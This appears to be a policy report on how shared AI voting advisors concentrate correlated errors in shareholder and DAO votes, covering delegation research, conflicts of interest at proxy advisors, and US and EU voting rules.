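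Suppose the algorithm ranks the best candidate first but mistakenly ranks a weak one second. If both firms use it, one hires the best candidate and the other hires the weak one. A separate evaluator at the second firm might have caught the mistake. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in one is often a better hire than the second choice in the other.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can each do best by adopting the same algorithm, whatever the other does, even though together they would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. An algorithm that has this effect and is more accurate than the evaluators always exists when the errors in rankings meet two conditions. One is that a fresh ranking gives a better pick than the second choice of the old one, as in the example. The other is that the firm choosing second does better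 when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Neither condition requires an unusual event that makes the algorithm fail.

The hiring result doesn't carry over directly to voting, because the harm in hiring comes from competition for the same candidates, whereas voters can all choose the same option. Shared advice harms a vote by placing many votes behind one mistake. The incentive is the same in both cases, however. In the 101-voter example, a voter who is right 60% of the time and cares about being right gains 15 percentage points of accuracy by following the advisor, and her switch barely affects the result. The model in which advice crowds out research has the same incentive structure.

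Even in hiring, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare loss in one model of a hiring market with shared advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk in such markets, but leaves open how large the loss is in other models.

### When delegation does harm

Delegating a vote to a person raises the same problem as following an advisor. Theorists have studied this problem in liquid democracy, a system in which people may vote or delegate, and a delegate may pass the votes on to someone else.

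Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, assumed that people delegate only to someone they know who is more likely to be right, which favors delegation. In their simplest example, everyone knows one expert who is right 80% of the time, and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. A large group is almost certain to be right if everyone votes, but if everyone delegates to the expert, the group is right only 80% of the time.

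Kahng and colleagues proved that no delegation rule based only on whom people know, such as delegating only if you know several experts, solves this problem in every network. They required a solution to have two modest properties. Delegation should help noticeably in at least some large groups ("positive gain"), and any harm it does should shrink toward zero as groups grow ("do no harm"). Any rule with the first property lacks the second. To prove this, they constructed a network in which so many people delegate to a few experts that the group is wrong whenever all those experts are wrong. The chance of this may be small, but it doesn't shrink as more people join, whereas direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer.

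They also found that capping the number of votes any delegate can receive avoids the problem, but someone has to coordinate the delegations to enforce the cap. As a real example of the danger, they mention a professor in the German Pirate Party who received so many delegations that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his "vote was like a decree". They also cite research that found the party's most powerful delegates generally voted reasonably and did not abuse their position.

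*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) is more favorable to delegation because it models the choice of delegate differently. Anyone may delegate to anyone, with some randomness, instead of choosing from a fixed circle of acquaintances. In this model, delegation does no harm in large groups if it raises average accuracy by at least a fixed amount and if the number of votes held by the largest delegate grows more slowly than the electorate.

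Several plausible delegation patterns provably satisfy both conditions. In one, less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegates at random. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate and tends to favor competent delegates. The votes scatter so widely that the largest number any delegate holds grows only logarithmically with the number of voters.

A popular AI advisor doesn't fit this model. If 30% of voters follow it whether the electorate is 100 people or a million, the number of votes it influences grows as fast as the electorate. The model's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so this doesn't prove that the advisor does harm. If fewer than one sixth of voters follow it, the others could still outvote its mistakes if each is right 60% of the time. But Halpern and colleagues' result offers no reassurance about a single widely used AI model,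 and only limited reassurance about DAOs where a handful of delegates hold most of the votes.

Another problem is that people often choose a delegate long before they know what the vote will be about. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) study groups that delegate before a public report comes out and vote afterward. Suppose the report is sound 70% of the time and misleading otherwise. Delegates who read it are right 90% of the time when it is sound and 30% when it is misleading, which averages 72%. People who ignore it are right 60% of the time either way. Delegating to the readers therefore looks better on average, but even a large group of them will almost always reach the wrong result when the report is misleading, so its majority is right only about 70% of the time. The majority of a large group that ignores the report would almost always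 be right. AI advisors that all read the same report before a merger vote could fail in the same way as the delegates, even if they run on different models.

People also seem to delegate too readily. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, ran two experiments in which participants could delegate to better-informed experts. According to Strnad's summary, in the experiment that allowed a precise comparison, participants delegated two to three times as often as was optimal. In both experiments, ordinary majority voting produced the most accurate decisions. Majority voting with the option to abstain was close behind, and liquid democracy was well behind. The delegates were human, so people might delegate to an AI system more or less often.

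### Votes with no right answer

The decisive range is arithmetic, so it applies to any vote, but the jury theorem applies only if one option is right. That can be the case when the vote turns on whether a merger price is too low or a piece of code is unsafe. Whether a company should give up some profit to cut its emissions depends partly on what its owners value, and Fulay and colleagues stress that shareholders' preferences differ. Strnad suggests that if a DAO's token price reflects everything its holders care about, the DAO could treat the option that raises the price most as the right one. This is hard to justify for a DAO that also serves users who own few tokens.

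When owners disagree about values, a better test of the result is whether it matches what most of them want. Suppose 55 of 101 equal owners would support a climate proposal if they thought it over. Thirty of the owners have personalized AI representatives vote for them, and a slight tilt leads five of these representatives to oppose the proposal when their owners would have supported it. The other 25 vote as their owners would have, but the proposal gets only 50 votes and fails.

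Owners with similar values should often vote alike, so neither correlation nor a low effective number of voters is in itself a flaw in such votes. Correlation becomes a problem when owners vote alike because of the advisor's leaning instead of their own.

### Unequal holdings

The examples so far gave everyone one vote, which is far from how shares and tokens are distributed. Xia and colleagues cite research on DAOs in which the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. If ten of 100 voters share this amount equally and the other 90 share the rest, the group counts as only 17 equal voters, even if all their judgments are independent. If H is the Herfindahl index of the holdings, the effective number becomes

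1 ÷ (H + (1 − H)r).

A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 17 to between six and seven.

Large holders have more reason to study a proposal, so giving them more weight could improve decisions. But the weights that would produce the best decisions differ much less than real holdings do. A voter who is right 99% of the time should get only about 11 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, while many large holders have thousands of times as many votes as small ones.

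Unequal holdings can also give an advisor control through very few followers. If four delegates hold 26%, 26%, 26% and 22% of the votes, any two of the three larger ones have a majority, so the fourth can never change a result. If two of the larger delegates start to follow the same AI model, the third becomes powerless too. An advisor's number of users is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

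### The same mistake at thousands of companies

An advisor to large investors affects votes at thousands of companies in a single season. Suppose 3,000 companies vote on the same kind of proposal, and each vote works like the example in which 30 voters follow the advisor and the rest are each right 60% of the time. On average, about 730 companies would reach the wrong result, compared with about 60 if nobody followed the advisor.

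The effect on investors depends on why the advisor errs. If its mistakes are unrelated from one company to the next, the number of wrong results will stay close to 730. If they all come from one flawed rule, such as a misreading of a standard clause in pay plans, the advisor will be right everywhere or wrong everywhere, with a 75% chance of almost no wrong results and a 25% chance of about 2,900. An index fund owns all these companies, so diversification does not protect it against a flawed rule. A director who serves on several boards could also lose every seat because of one wrong record.

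A widespread mistake caused by shared advice is easier to notice than scattered ones, and correcting one rule fixes it everywhere, but only if someone recognizes it as a mistake. If an advisor misreads a clause, complaints from companies may reveal the error. But if it slightly overrates a common kind of merger, people may never discover the error, because nobody sees what would have happened after the opposite vote.

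Using different models may not provide much protection against shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which made the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro also tested whether the models' errors appeared in people's forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, after ChatGPT's release. People's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but their movement toward the truth explained this, and Spiro detected no separate influence. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and these forecasters had little reason to defer to the models because they were more accurate than the models. Small shareholders and busy fund managers usually have more reason to defer.

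## Who can steer a shared advisor

When many voters follow one advisor, anyone who can change its recommendations can change how they all vote. An advisor is captured when someone who gains from those votes controls it or its inputs. People can also steer an advisor by accident, for example by updating a model or entering a wrong fact in a database.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone capturing an AI voting advisor and changing the result of a shareholder or DAO vote. There is evidence that business interests affected ISS's advice, that language models favor certain companies when they recommend investments, and that one false sentence can change a model's answer. It is unknown whether any of these effects has changed how an AI system's followers voted.

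| Point of control | What that party could gain | How a change would reach the votes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Goodwill of corporate customers, support for its own board | Every tool built on the model starts to answer differently | The developer, and clients who rerun old proposals |
| Author of the policy or prompt | Votes that suit its other business | The new wording applies to every matching proposal | Anyone if the policy is public, only staff if the change is in a prompt |
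| Supplier of data | Fees from the companies it rates | Each client's rules use the changed figure | The company concerned, if it can see its record |
| Voting platform | Votes for whoever chose the default | Ballots that nobody edits follow the default | Users who check their settings |
| Company or DAO proposer | A favorable result | The advisor treats its text as evidence | Opponents, and readers who check other sources |

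The prompt may be the easiest of these to change without anyone noticing. Sadowsky (2026) writes in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* that AI moves judgment "upstream", into the design of the model, its training data and the rules for overriding it. JPMorgan's proxy committees review and approve its voting guidelines every year, but its published voting process includes no similar review of the instructions given to an AI tool. An instruction to give more weight to the board's arguments could tip many borderline votes without any change to the public guidelines.

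A widely used policy also gives governments and campaigners a single target. Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan dropped ISS and Glass Lewis days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate proxy advisors. The timing doesn't show that the order caused the decision.

### What happened when ISS got a competitor

ISS sells voting advice to investors, and a subsidiary sells governance consulting to the companies those investors vote on. ISS could therefore gain consulting business by judging corporate clients leniently. It separates the two businesses with internal firewalls, but Iwasaki (2025) points out in *Proxy Advisors Under Artificial Intelligence* that there is little independent oversight of whether the firewalls work.

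Li (2016), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, looked for favoritism by studying what ISS did after Glass Lewis, which had no such consulting business, began to cover a company. Investors could then compare the two firms' advice, so favoritism became riskier for ISS. Li used large companies as a stand-in for likely consulting clients and in effect measured

extra change = change in ISS's support at likely clients − change at other companies.

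ISS became tougher on the likely clients than on the others. If it had tightened its standards equally for everyone, the extra change would have been zero. The effect appeared for executive pay plans and major governance proposals, but not for routine or social ones. It was weaker for uncontested director elections, where ISS's guidelines are more transparent and leave less room for favoritism. Even in those elections, it appeared for first-time nominees and at underperforming companies.

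Glass Lewis tended to add larger and better-performing companies, and ones where investors had disagreed with ISS. The 2018 version of *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* says the factors behind these choices do not explain the results.

Li also considers the innocent explanation that companies buying ISS's advice may have had better proposals and deserved more support. That would explain why ISS favored its clients but not why it became stricter with them once a competitor arrived. It is harder to rule out that ISS's analysts worked more carefully on large companies when a competitor could expose their mistakes. More careful work would also have the greatest effect on unfamiliar nominees and complicated pay plans. Because Li inferred who the clients were from company size, the study is good evidence that competition changed ISS's advice and somewhat weaker evidence that consulting fees had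 distorted it. The governance-consultant pattern that Lee and Souther found also suggests such distortion but has a similar weakness.

The possible favoritism did some harm. Among proposals with potentially biased ISS support, Li compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Companies where the proposals passed performed marginally worse afterward, and their executives received unusually high pay. Still, Li does not conclude that investors would be better off without ISS. Li also doubts that competition alone can remove the conflict, because some institutions feel legally safer buying from the best-known advisor.

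### Banks and AI vendors with corporate clients

An asset manager that replaces ISS with its own system avoids ISS's conflicts of interest but may have others. JPMorgan Chase advises corporations on mergers and on defending against activists, while its asset-management arm votes shares in many of the same corporations, so a vote against a client's merger could cost the bank a fee.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management lists this conflict in its voting guidelines, along with votes on JPMorgan's own stock and votes at companies that are clients or "critical" vendors. It can respond by removing or isolating staff, following a guideline that fixes the vote in advance, or giving the decision to an independent outside service. Fixed guidelines help little with mergers and contested elections, which the firm decides case by case.

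JPMorgan may also ask its proxy committee for permission to vote against a proposal on which the bank is advising, instead of handing the vote to an outsider. In a merger, that would usually mean voting against the bank's client. But if the bank is helping a company resist an activist, a vote against the activist's proposal would help the client. This is partly why the committee has to review each request.

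These safeguards mainly control what people know and do, so they would not remove a preference already in an AI tool. Iwasaki describes two ways such a preference could arise. A proxy advisor could deliberately train a system on favorable recommendations for its clients. Or its staff could circulate a client's documents internally as examples of good governance, and another team could later use them as training data without knowing where they came from. The system would then learn to associate the client's name or writing style with a favorable recommendation. Iwasaki gives no example of this happening, but the second route is plausible because it requires no bad intent.

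Iwasaki also discusses how an advisor may gain from stirring up controversy, because proxy advice is worth more when votes are close. If the advisor trained a system on recommendations that changed a result, treating them as its best work, the system might learn to produce disputes instead of good votes.

A base model developer's nearest counterpart to ISS's consulting is selling AI to the companies on the ballot. Some developers are also on the ballot themselves. For example, an investor might use Google's Gemini to vote on the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AI vendors can also have business ties with asset managers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) announced in October that its subsidiary 55ip would bring its tax technology into Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors. This shows that the two firms do business together, but it is not evidence that Claude favors JPMorgan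 or that JPMorgan uses Claude for voting.

An AI developer probably has less incentive than ISS to favor its customers. Its revenue barely depends on voting advice, and none of its employees write the recommendation on a particular client's pay plan. But Li's method might miss any favoritism that did arise, because most large companies may soon buy from one of a few AI vendors. With few non-customers for comparison, favoring customers would look like a general leaning toward management. There is no sign of such a leaning so far. The four chatbots in Kekst CNC's test backed companies less often than shareholders did.

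Competition might not correct the problem either. Li's result depends on investors being able to see that Glass Lewis had reached a different conclusion. If each manager's AI tool gives its advice in private, outsiders can't make that comparison.

### One update, many votes

Suppose tools built on one model direct 30% of the votes at 3,000 companies. In April, the developer releases a new version that is slightly stricter on executive pay. It opposes 5% of the pay plans that the old version would have supported, or 150 if the old version would have supported them all. At a company where 90% of the other votes are in favor, support falls from

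0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 93%

to

0.70 × 0.90 = 63%.

The plan still passes with 63% support, but ISS may later recommend votes against the directors responsible when support is below 70%, so the update could also affect the next year's elections. Each company would see only its own drop in support and might reasonably blame its pay plan. The developer could see the whole pattern only if it knew that clients were using its model to vote.

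Nobody has documented such an event in shareholder voting. The closest precedent may be in sustainability ratings. Iwasaki cites an analysis by the investment firm D. E. Shaw of how one major agency scored companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. The average score rose by about 18% between 2015 and 2021. Changes in the weights of key items, the makeup of the index and the amount companies disclosed together accounted for roughly a third of the increase. The agency probably used mostly fixed rules rather than AI. The example shows that many companies' scores can rise together without a matching change in their behavior, although the weights explain only part of the increase.

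A wrong fact in a shared database can spread in the same way. Sadowsky imagines a board chair who shares a name with an executive involved in a scandal at another company. An AI system confuses the two and marks the chair as a governance risk. The company may find out only when it sees the vote result.

Companies have a better chance of answering advice they know about. Iwasaki describes a case in which some Indian proxy advisors opposed independent directors at Zee Entertainment over alleged conflicts of interest and pending criminal charges. The company called their reports inaccurate, and shareholders eventually approved the appointments. Voters could hear both sides, though the outcome doesn't prove the company was right.

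Some data errors are subtler than a mistaken identity. Brutian and Beigi (2026), in *AI and the Fiduciary Test*, note that an outside director in Japan is not equivalent to an independent director under US rules. If a supplier records both under one heading, a policy that requires a majority of independent directors will give wrong answers in one of the countries. The same can happen if a database mixes company-reported emissions with model estimates. The recommendation looks normal, and the problem appears only when someone traces it back to the source. Brutian and Beigi have a reason to stress this risk, because they work for Glass Lewis, which sells data that it describes as more carefully controlled, but their examples are sound.

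### Preferences that come with the model

A base model can also favor some companies without anyone having intended it. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven language models what to invest in. They wrote 16,200 prompts that varied the budget, time frame, tolerance for risk, market conditions and type of investment, and put each one to every model five times. This gave

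16,200 × 7 × 5 = 567,000 samples.

The recommendations were highly concentrated. The amounts the models suggested investing had an average Gini coefficient, the inequality measure used earlier for token holdings, of about 0.93. Recommendations were most concentrated for stocks. The number of stocks named ranged from 278 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2,961 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the models all favored Apple and Microsoft. Prompts meant to reduce the bias did not remove it.

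A high Gini coefficient does not by itself show that the advice was bad, because anyone who buys the whole stock market in proportion to companies' size also puts far more money into Apple than into a small manufacturer. The shared preference is more relevant to voting, since it would affect even investors who had chosen different models. Developers have since replaced all seven models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

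A model that recommends Apple's stock would also not necessarily support Apple's board, since it could rate a company highly as an investment and still oppose its pay plan. Researchers could test for a connection by giving a model the same proposal under different company names. Lee and Souther did something similar by removing the names, and Llama's overall agreement with ISS barely changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because some recommendations could have become more favorable and others less so without changing overall agreement.

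### Who chooses the default

A platform can be completely open about steering votes. In 2025, ExxonMobil introduced a retail voting program that votes members' shares as the board recommends, and the program is now available to other companies. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that in September 2026 SEC staff cleared a version designed by Tesla and said that any company running its program the same way could rely on the decision. Goldman Sachs received its own clearance the day before.

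Goldman's figures show what a board could gain. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and about a quarter of the shares did not vote. As a share of all stock, that is roughly 50% in favor, 25% against and 25% not voting. If a third of the unvoted shares had followed the board automatically, opposition would have fallen from 33% to

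25 ÷ (75 + 8.3) = 30%.

If all of them had, it would have fallen to 25%. No shareholder would have changed her mind.

Shareholders choose to join and know whom they are following, so this is not capture in the sense of a hidden takeover. But the shareholder activist James McRitchie calls the approved design "blatantly one-sided" because it doesn't let people set standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as limits on pay. SEC staff replied in October that companies don't have to offer alternatives, and that a program could, with certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations.

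That third party could presumably be an AI voting advisor. Tesla envisions online hubs where an investor could join several companies' programs at once, and the operator of such a hub would have some influence over which option investors see first. Companies made little use of these programs in the 2026 season, so their effect on vote results is still unknown.

### Writing for an AI reader

Companies have always written proxy statements to win votes, and making them easy for an AI system to understand is not improper. Sadowsky describes a board that delays replacing its chief executive to keep the company stable during an acquisition. If the reasons are scattered across filings and earnings calls, an AI system may treat the delay as a failure to plan. Explaining the decision in one place would help human readers too. Sadowsky advises boards to provide such explanations but not to tailor their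 disclosures to algorithms.

Ordinary persuasion can still give one side an advantage. Press releases and company websites made up about half of the sources the chatbots cited in Kekst CNC's test, so whoever publishes the most may influence the advice most. On Arbitrum, Event Horizon supplied both the AI agents that voted on their pool's future and some of the forum posts those agents read.

A text can also mislead without containing a false statement. Brutian and Beigi describe a medical-device company whose board wanted to sell it. After shareholders resisted, the board held a "go-shop", a period in which a company looks for better offers. It contacted 21 parties, received no competing offer and presented this as evidence that the price was the best available. But the terms gave the original buyer a full copy of any rival offer and four days to respond. Glass Lewis concluded that these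 terms discouraged other bidders, and it continued to oppose the sale.

Brutian and Beigi say that an AI system that merely extracts data could not have reached this conclusion, but they don't test this claim. A current model might well identify the problem from the full terms, though it would be more likely to miss it given only the board's summary.

Deception goes further, because the author makes a false claim or tries to make the system reach a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Hu and Zhao's experiment with stock ratings showed that false claims can mislead AI systems.

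The temptation to steer a shared advisor may be greatest in DAOs, where a proposal may have the treasury pay the person who wrote it, and the payment can happen automatically. In a contested corporate election, the other side has a reason to check every claim, but many DAO proposals and routine corporate items have no organized opponent, so a false claim is more likely to go unanswered.

### Why a larger following makes an advisor a better target

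Suppose an acquirer would gain $10 million if a merger passes, and an advisor is going to oppose it. Support among the other voters is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 80%. The most the acquirer could gain on average by reversing the advice is

$10 million × chance that support falls in the decisive range.

| Following share | Chance that reversing the advice changes the result | Expected gain |
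|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | $0.9 million |
| 10% | 19% | $1.9 million |
| 20% | 42% | $4.2 million |
| 40% | 100% | $10 million |

Eight times as many followers make the advisor about eleven times as valuable to influence. The effort needed to influence it probably rises more slowly, because a persuasive or misleading document takes the same work to write whether the system reading it directs 5% or 40% of the votes. A popular advisor may have better defenses and more people watching it, which would offset some of the difference. On a routine item that nearly everyone supports, influencing the advisor would be worth almost nothing.

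Suppose four advisors with 10% each replace the one with 40%, and all four oppose the merger. Reversing one advisor's recommendation gives the acquirer only a 22% chance of winning, and the acquirer must reverse all four to be certain of it. This protection disappears if the four advisors share a base model or a database that the acquirer can influence, because one change would then reverse all four recommendations.

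### What is easier to check in an AI advisor

An AI system that applies a written policy the same way to every company leaves less room than a human advisor for quiet favors to clients. Both Iwasaki and Glass Lewis count consistency among AI's main benefits, though Iwasaki distinguishes treating similar cases alike from giving the same answer to companies in different situations. Consistency also means that a biased rule will produce the same bias at every company.

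Rerunning the system is a stronger safeguard. An auditor can rerun last year's proposals with the company's name changed, a disputed document removed, or the previous version of the model in use. An ISS analyst cannot forget that a company is a client and judge its pay plan afresh. Li had to infer favoritism from the timing of Glass Lewis's expansion, but an auditor with access to an AI advisor could test for it directly in a few days.

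This works only if someone has kept the model version, the instructions and everything the system read. An outsider testing a public chatbot has none of these, and the chatbots in Kekst CNC's test often changed their answers from one day to the next. An auditor would also need to suspect the right kind of bias. Changing the company's name would expose a preference for that name, but not a rule that benefits all of a bank's clients. Iwasaki argues that insiders who saw the choices being made may be needed to report such problems.

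AI can also help expose bias in human advice. Lee and Souther compared ISS's advice with their model's on thousands of proposals to look for cases where ISS was unusually favorable to management. An investor can use such differences to decide which recommendations to examine first, although a difference alone does not show which source is biased. An investor that drops its human advisor and keeps only the AI system can no longer make that comparison.

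## Rules and voting arrangements that limit dependence on one advisor

Regulators wrote most existing rules on voting advice with firms such as ISS in mind. Some of these rules also apply to the use of AI voting advisors, because they bind the investment manager that casts the vote, regardless of where its advice comes from.

### The duties of a manager that votes for clients

In the United States, an investment adviser that votes clients' shares owes them a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The SEC restated both at the start of December 2026 in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. The duty of care requires the adviser to understand the client's objectives, vote in the client's best interest, and investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser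 to disclose conflicts of interest and get the client's informed consent to them.

A manager owes these duties whether its recommendations come from ISS or from an in-house AI tool. A manager that never compared the tool's output with the proxy statements would struggle to show that it had investigated anything. But the SEC has penalized automatic voting only once, according to Hu, Bishop and Partnoy's *Mirror Voting* (2026). In 2022, it fined the fund adviser Toews $150,000. At more than 200 meetings, Toews had followed the boards rather than a proxy advisor, supporting every management proposal and opposing every shareholder proposal without reviewing them.

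In a January 2026 speech, the SEC's Brian Daly welcomed AI under human review and said that managers who use it should consider transparency, auditability and their duties to clients. He suggested that clients might worry if a manager's votes on non-routine items nearly match a proxy advisor's standard policy. Clients might also worry about votes that nearly match the output of a popular AI model, but they can't check for this because a model has no standard list of recommendations. Daly was giving his own views, which do not bind the SEC.

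Daly also acknowledged that the SEC may have contributed to reliance on proxy advisors. Its staff wrote letters in 2004 indicating that a manager could avoid its own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to a proxy advisor. The SEC has since withdrawn the letters, which removes one legal reason to use ISS.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the SEC to consider making proxy advisors register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts. It also told the SEC to examine whether asset managers breach their duties by following proxy advisors on environmental and social factors. Most of these measures would not apply to a manager that builds its own tool, as JPMorgan did with Proxy IQ, because they target firms that sell advice and the clients who follow it.

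The December 2026 guidance addresses whether managers have to vote at all. A manager and a client with a passive strategy, such as an index fund or a quantitative fund, can agree that the manager will not vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters such as mergers. They can also choose mirror voting, which casts the fund's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes, or pass-through voting, which lets the fund's investors choose (Almazora, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, 2026). In a speech on December 3, SEC chairman Paul Atkins urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

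The Justice Department has treated the concentration of proxy advice as a competition problem. In a 1987 letter, it told ISS that it did not intend to challenge the firm's business, on the understanding that ISS would advise on voting rights and governance but not on companies' operations. The department withdrew the letter on August 5, 2026, saying that the letter no longer reflected ISS's business and citing concentration among proxy advisors, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). It did not accuse ISS of breaking the law, and said that following an advisor's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns. On that reasoning, investors' use of the same AI model would not by itself raise them either, though a dominant seller of AI voting tools might face the same scrutiny as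 ISS.

In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC proposes to leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. This could reduce the number of contested votes on which advisors can influence their followers, even if advisors keep all of those followers.

### Whether investors who follow one advisor form a group

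Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an investor that acquires more than 5% of a public company to disclose its identity and plans, and it counts investors who act together as a "group" as a single holder. The executive order told the SEC to analyze whether managers that coordinate their votes through a proxy advisor form such a group. If they do, 30 managers that each own 0.4% of a company and follow the same advisor would count as one holder with 12%, which is over the threshold.

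Asaro, Altman and Daniel write in *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices and Adviser Reliance* that members of a group can face extra disclosure requirements, the surrender of some trading profits and a ban on short selling. They say that treating investors as a group when they do not know how the others are voting, or even that the others exist, would depart sharply from the SEC's earlier guidance, because such investors can hardly be acting in concert. Daly raised the idea in his speech only as an issue to consider.

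The case for treating users of one AI model as a group would be weaker still. ISS's clients know that they and many others use ISS's policy, while managers that use the same general-purpose model may give it different instructions and know nothing about each other. The case would be stronger if a vendor showed its clients how the others planned to vote, or if several managers agreed in advance to follow the same tool. No rule or court decision appears to apply Section 13(d) to users of an AI model.

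A broad definition of a group could also backfire by giving managers a reason to leave a well-known advisor for private tools whose common source nobody could see. The managers' errors might be just as correlated as before but harder for outsiders to detect.

### State and European rules

In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 2337, which requires proxy advisors to disclose when their advice is based on something other than shareholders' financial interests. In some cases, an advisor must also disclose that it has given clients conflicting recommendations on the same item. ISS and Glass Lewis sued on free-speech grounds, and in August 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Texas from enforcing the law against them.

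The requirement about conflicting advice could be a problem for customized AI advisors, which should give different recommendations to clients with different policies. A vendor could avoid some legal risk by giving every client the same recommendation, which would make its clients' votes more alike.

The European Union relies mainly on disclosure. Its Shareholder Rights Directive, amended in 2017, requires proxy advisors to publish the main features of their methods and models, their main information sources and their voting policies. They must also tell clients about conflicts of interest. An investor would want to know much of this about an AI voting advisor. But these rules apply only to firms that analyze companies commercially to inform investors' votes, so they would not cover a tool that a manager builds for its own use. Managers must instead disclose how they voted, explain their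 most significant votes and describe their use of proxy advisors, or explain why they have not disclosed this.

The table gives a likely reading of who these rules would cover:

| | Firm that sells voting advice | Manager with an in-house AI tool | Developer that only rents out the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duties when voting for clients | Indirectly, through its clients | Yes | No |
| Measures in the executive order | Yes | Mostly not | No |
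| Texas law | Yes, but blocked for ISS and Glass Lewis in August 2025 | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU directive | Yes | Reports on its votes, not on the model | Probably not |

None of these rules would clearly require a manager to name the base model behind its votes.

### Abstention and mirror voting

A voting arrangement can reduce dependence on an advisor by lowering the advisor's following share or by making voters' errors more independent. Abstention and mirror voting can increase dependence because they leave the result to whoever still votes.

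Suppose an advisor directs a fraction f of all votes, index funds cast a fraction m, and a fraction a of the index funds' votes follow the advisor. If the index funds abstain or mirror the other shareholders, the advisor's share of the votes that decide the result becomes

(f − a × m) ÷ (1 − m).

Index funds cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest US companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting*. Having these funds abstain, or mirror how other shareholders vote, reduces dependence on an advisor only if the funds follow it more than other voters do. For example, if 20% of all votes follow the advisor, including a tenth of the index funds' votes, abstention or mirroring raises the advisor's share to 23%. If the 20% instead includes 40% of the index funds' votes, the advisor's share falls to 13%.

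The largest index managers mostly do not follow ISS's recommendations, so ISS would probably gain influence if they stopped making their own decisions. It would lose influence if the quantitative funds that vote by its default settings stopped voting. The SEC's guidance allows both, so the effect on ISS will depend on which managers use the guidance.

Some supporters of mirror voting want to weaken BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, while others want to weaken proxy advisors. Hu and colleagues point out that these aims may conflict. A bill in Congress, the INDEX Act, would have large index funds use mirror voting unless their investors gave other instructions.

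To estimate the effects, the researchers recalculated the results of about 645,000 votes from 2005 to 2025. In the June 2026 version of their paper, only 12 results changed when index funds mirrored the other shareholders, compared with 1,439 when the funds followed management and 2,890 when they followed ISS. The ISS figure is about one result in 200, and nearly all of those changes went against management. It gives a rough idea of what could happen if all index funds adopted the same advisor.

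The figure of 12 is weak evidence about the effect of mirror voting, because the method almost guarantees a low number. The researchers assumed that index funds had split their votes in the same proportions as all shareholders. If 60% of all votes favored a proposal, they assumed 60% support among the index funds, which implies 60% among everyone else. If the funds then mirror everyone else, total support is still 60%. The 12 exceptions came from the way the calculation handled abstentions.

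A later version by Hu and colleagues uses a refined method and reports that mirroring would have changed less than half a percent of results. In a sample of the same size, that would be at most about 3,200 results. They still find mirroring the least disruptive of the rules they studied, but they do not endorse it.

Abstention can also leave a meeting without a quorum. The June version estimated that about one meeting in ten would have lacked a quorum if index funds had not taken part, while the SEC cites an estimate of about 3% from the September version. A formal "abstain" vote counts toward the quorum, but on about 15% of the items in the June sample it also had the effect of a vote against.

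Mirror voting can supply a quorum when few people have voted. *Mirroring the Market* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 shares. An index fund holds 50, and 50 other shareholders hold one each. If only one of them votes, and votes in favor, the fund mirrors that vote, so 51 shares are present and all of them support the proposal. An AI advisor that votes automatically would often be among the few voters when turnout is low, so mirror voting could greatly increase its influence.

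These historical calculations assume that nobody would change their behavior, but other shareholders might vote differently, or do more or less research, if they knew index funds would copy their votes. In *House of Mirrors*, Lund and Talley (2026) model these reactions and argue that mirroring can distort both collective decisions and the incentive to gather information.

### Pass-through voting

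Pass-through voting lets a fund's votes follow several policies instead of one. By July 31, 2026, the 507,000 participants in Vanguard's program had $151.3 billion in assets, up from $9 billion a year earlier, Almazora reports. Weighted by assets, 38% of choices went to a board-aligned policy, 28% to the funds' own policy and 1% to mirror voting. Even if the remaining third had all gone to a single policy, the effective number of sources behind these votes would be about three, compared with one if Vanguard had cast them all.

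Pass-through voting therefore spreads out the sources of votes, at least among participants. But $151.3 billion is less than 5% of the $3.3 trillion that was eligible earlier. The board-aligned policy, the most popular choice, follows a different board at each company, so one board's mistake does not spread across the market, but the policy provides no check on management.

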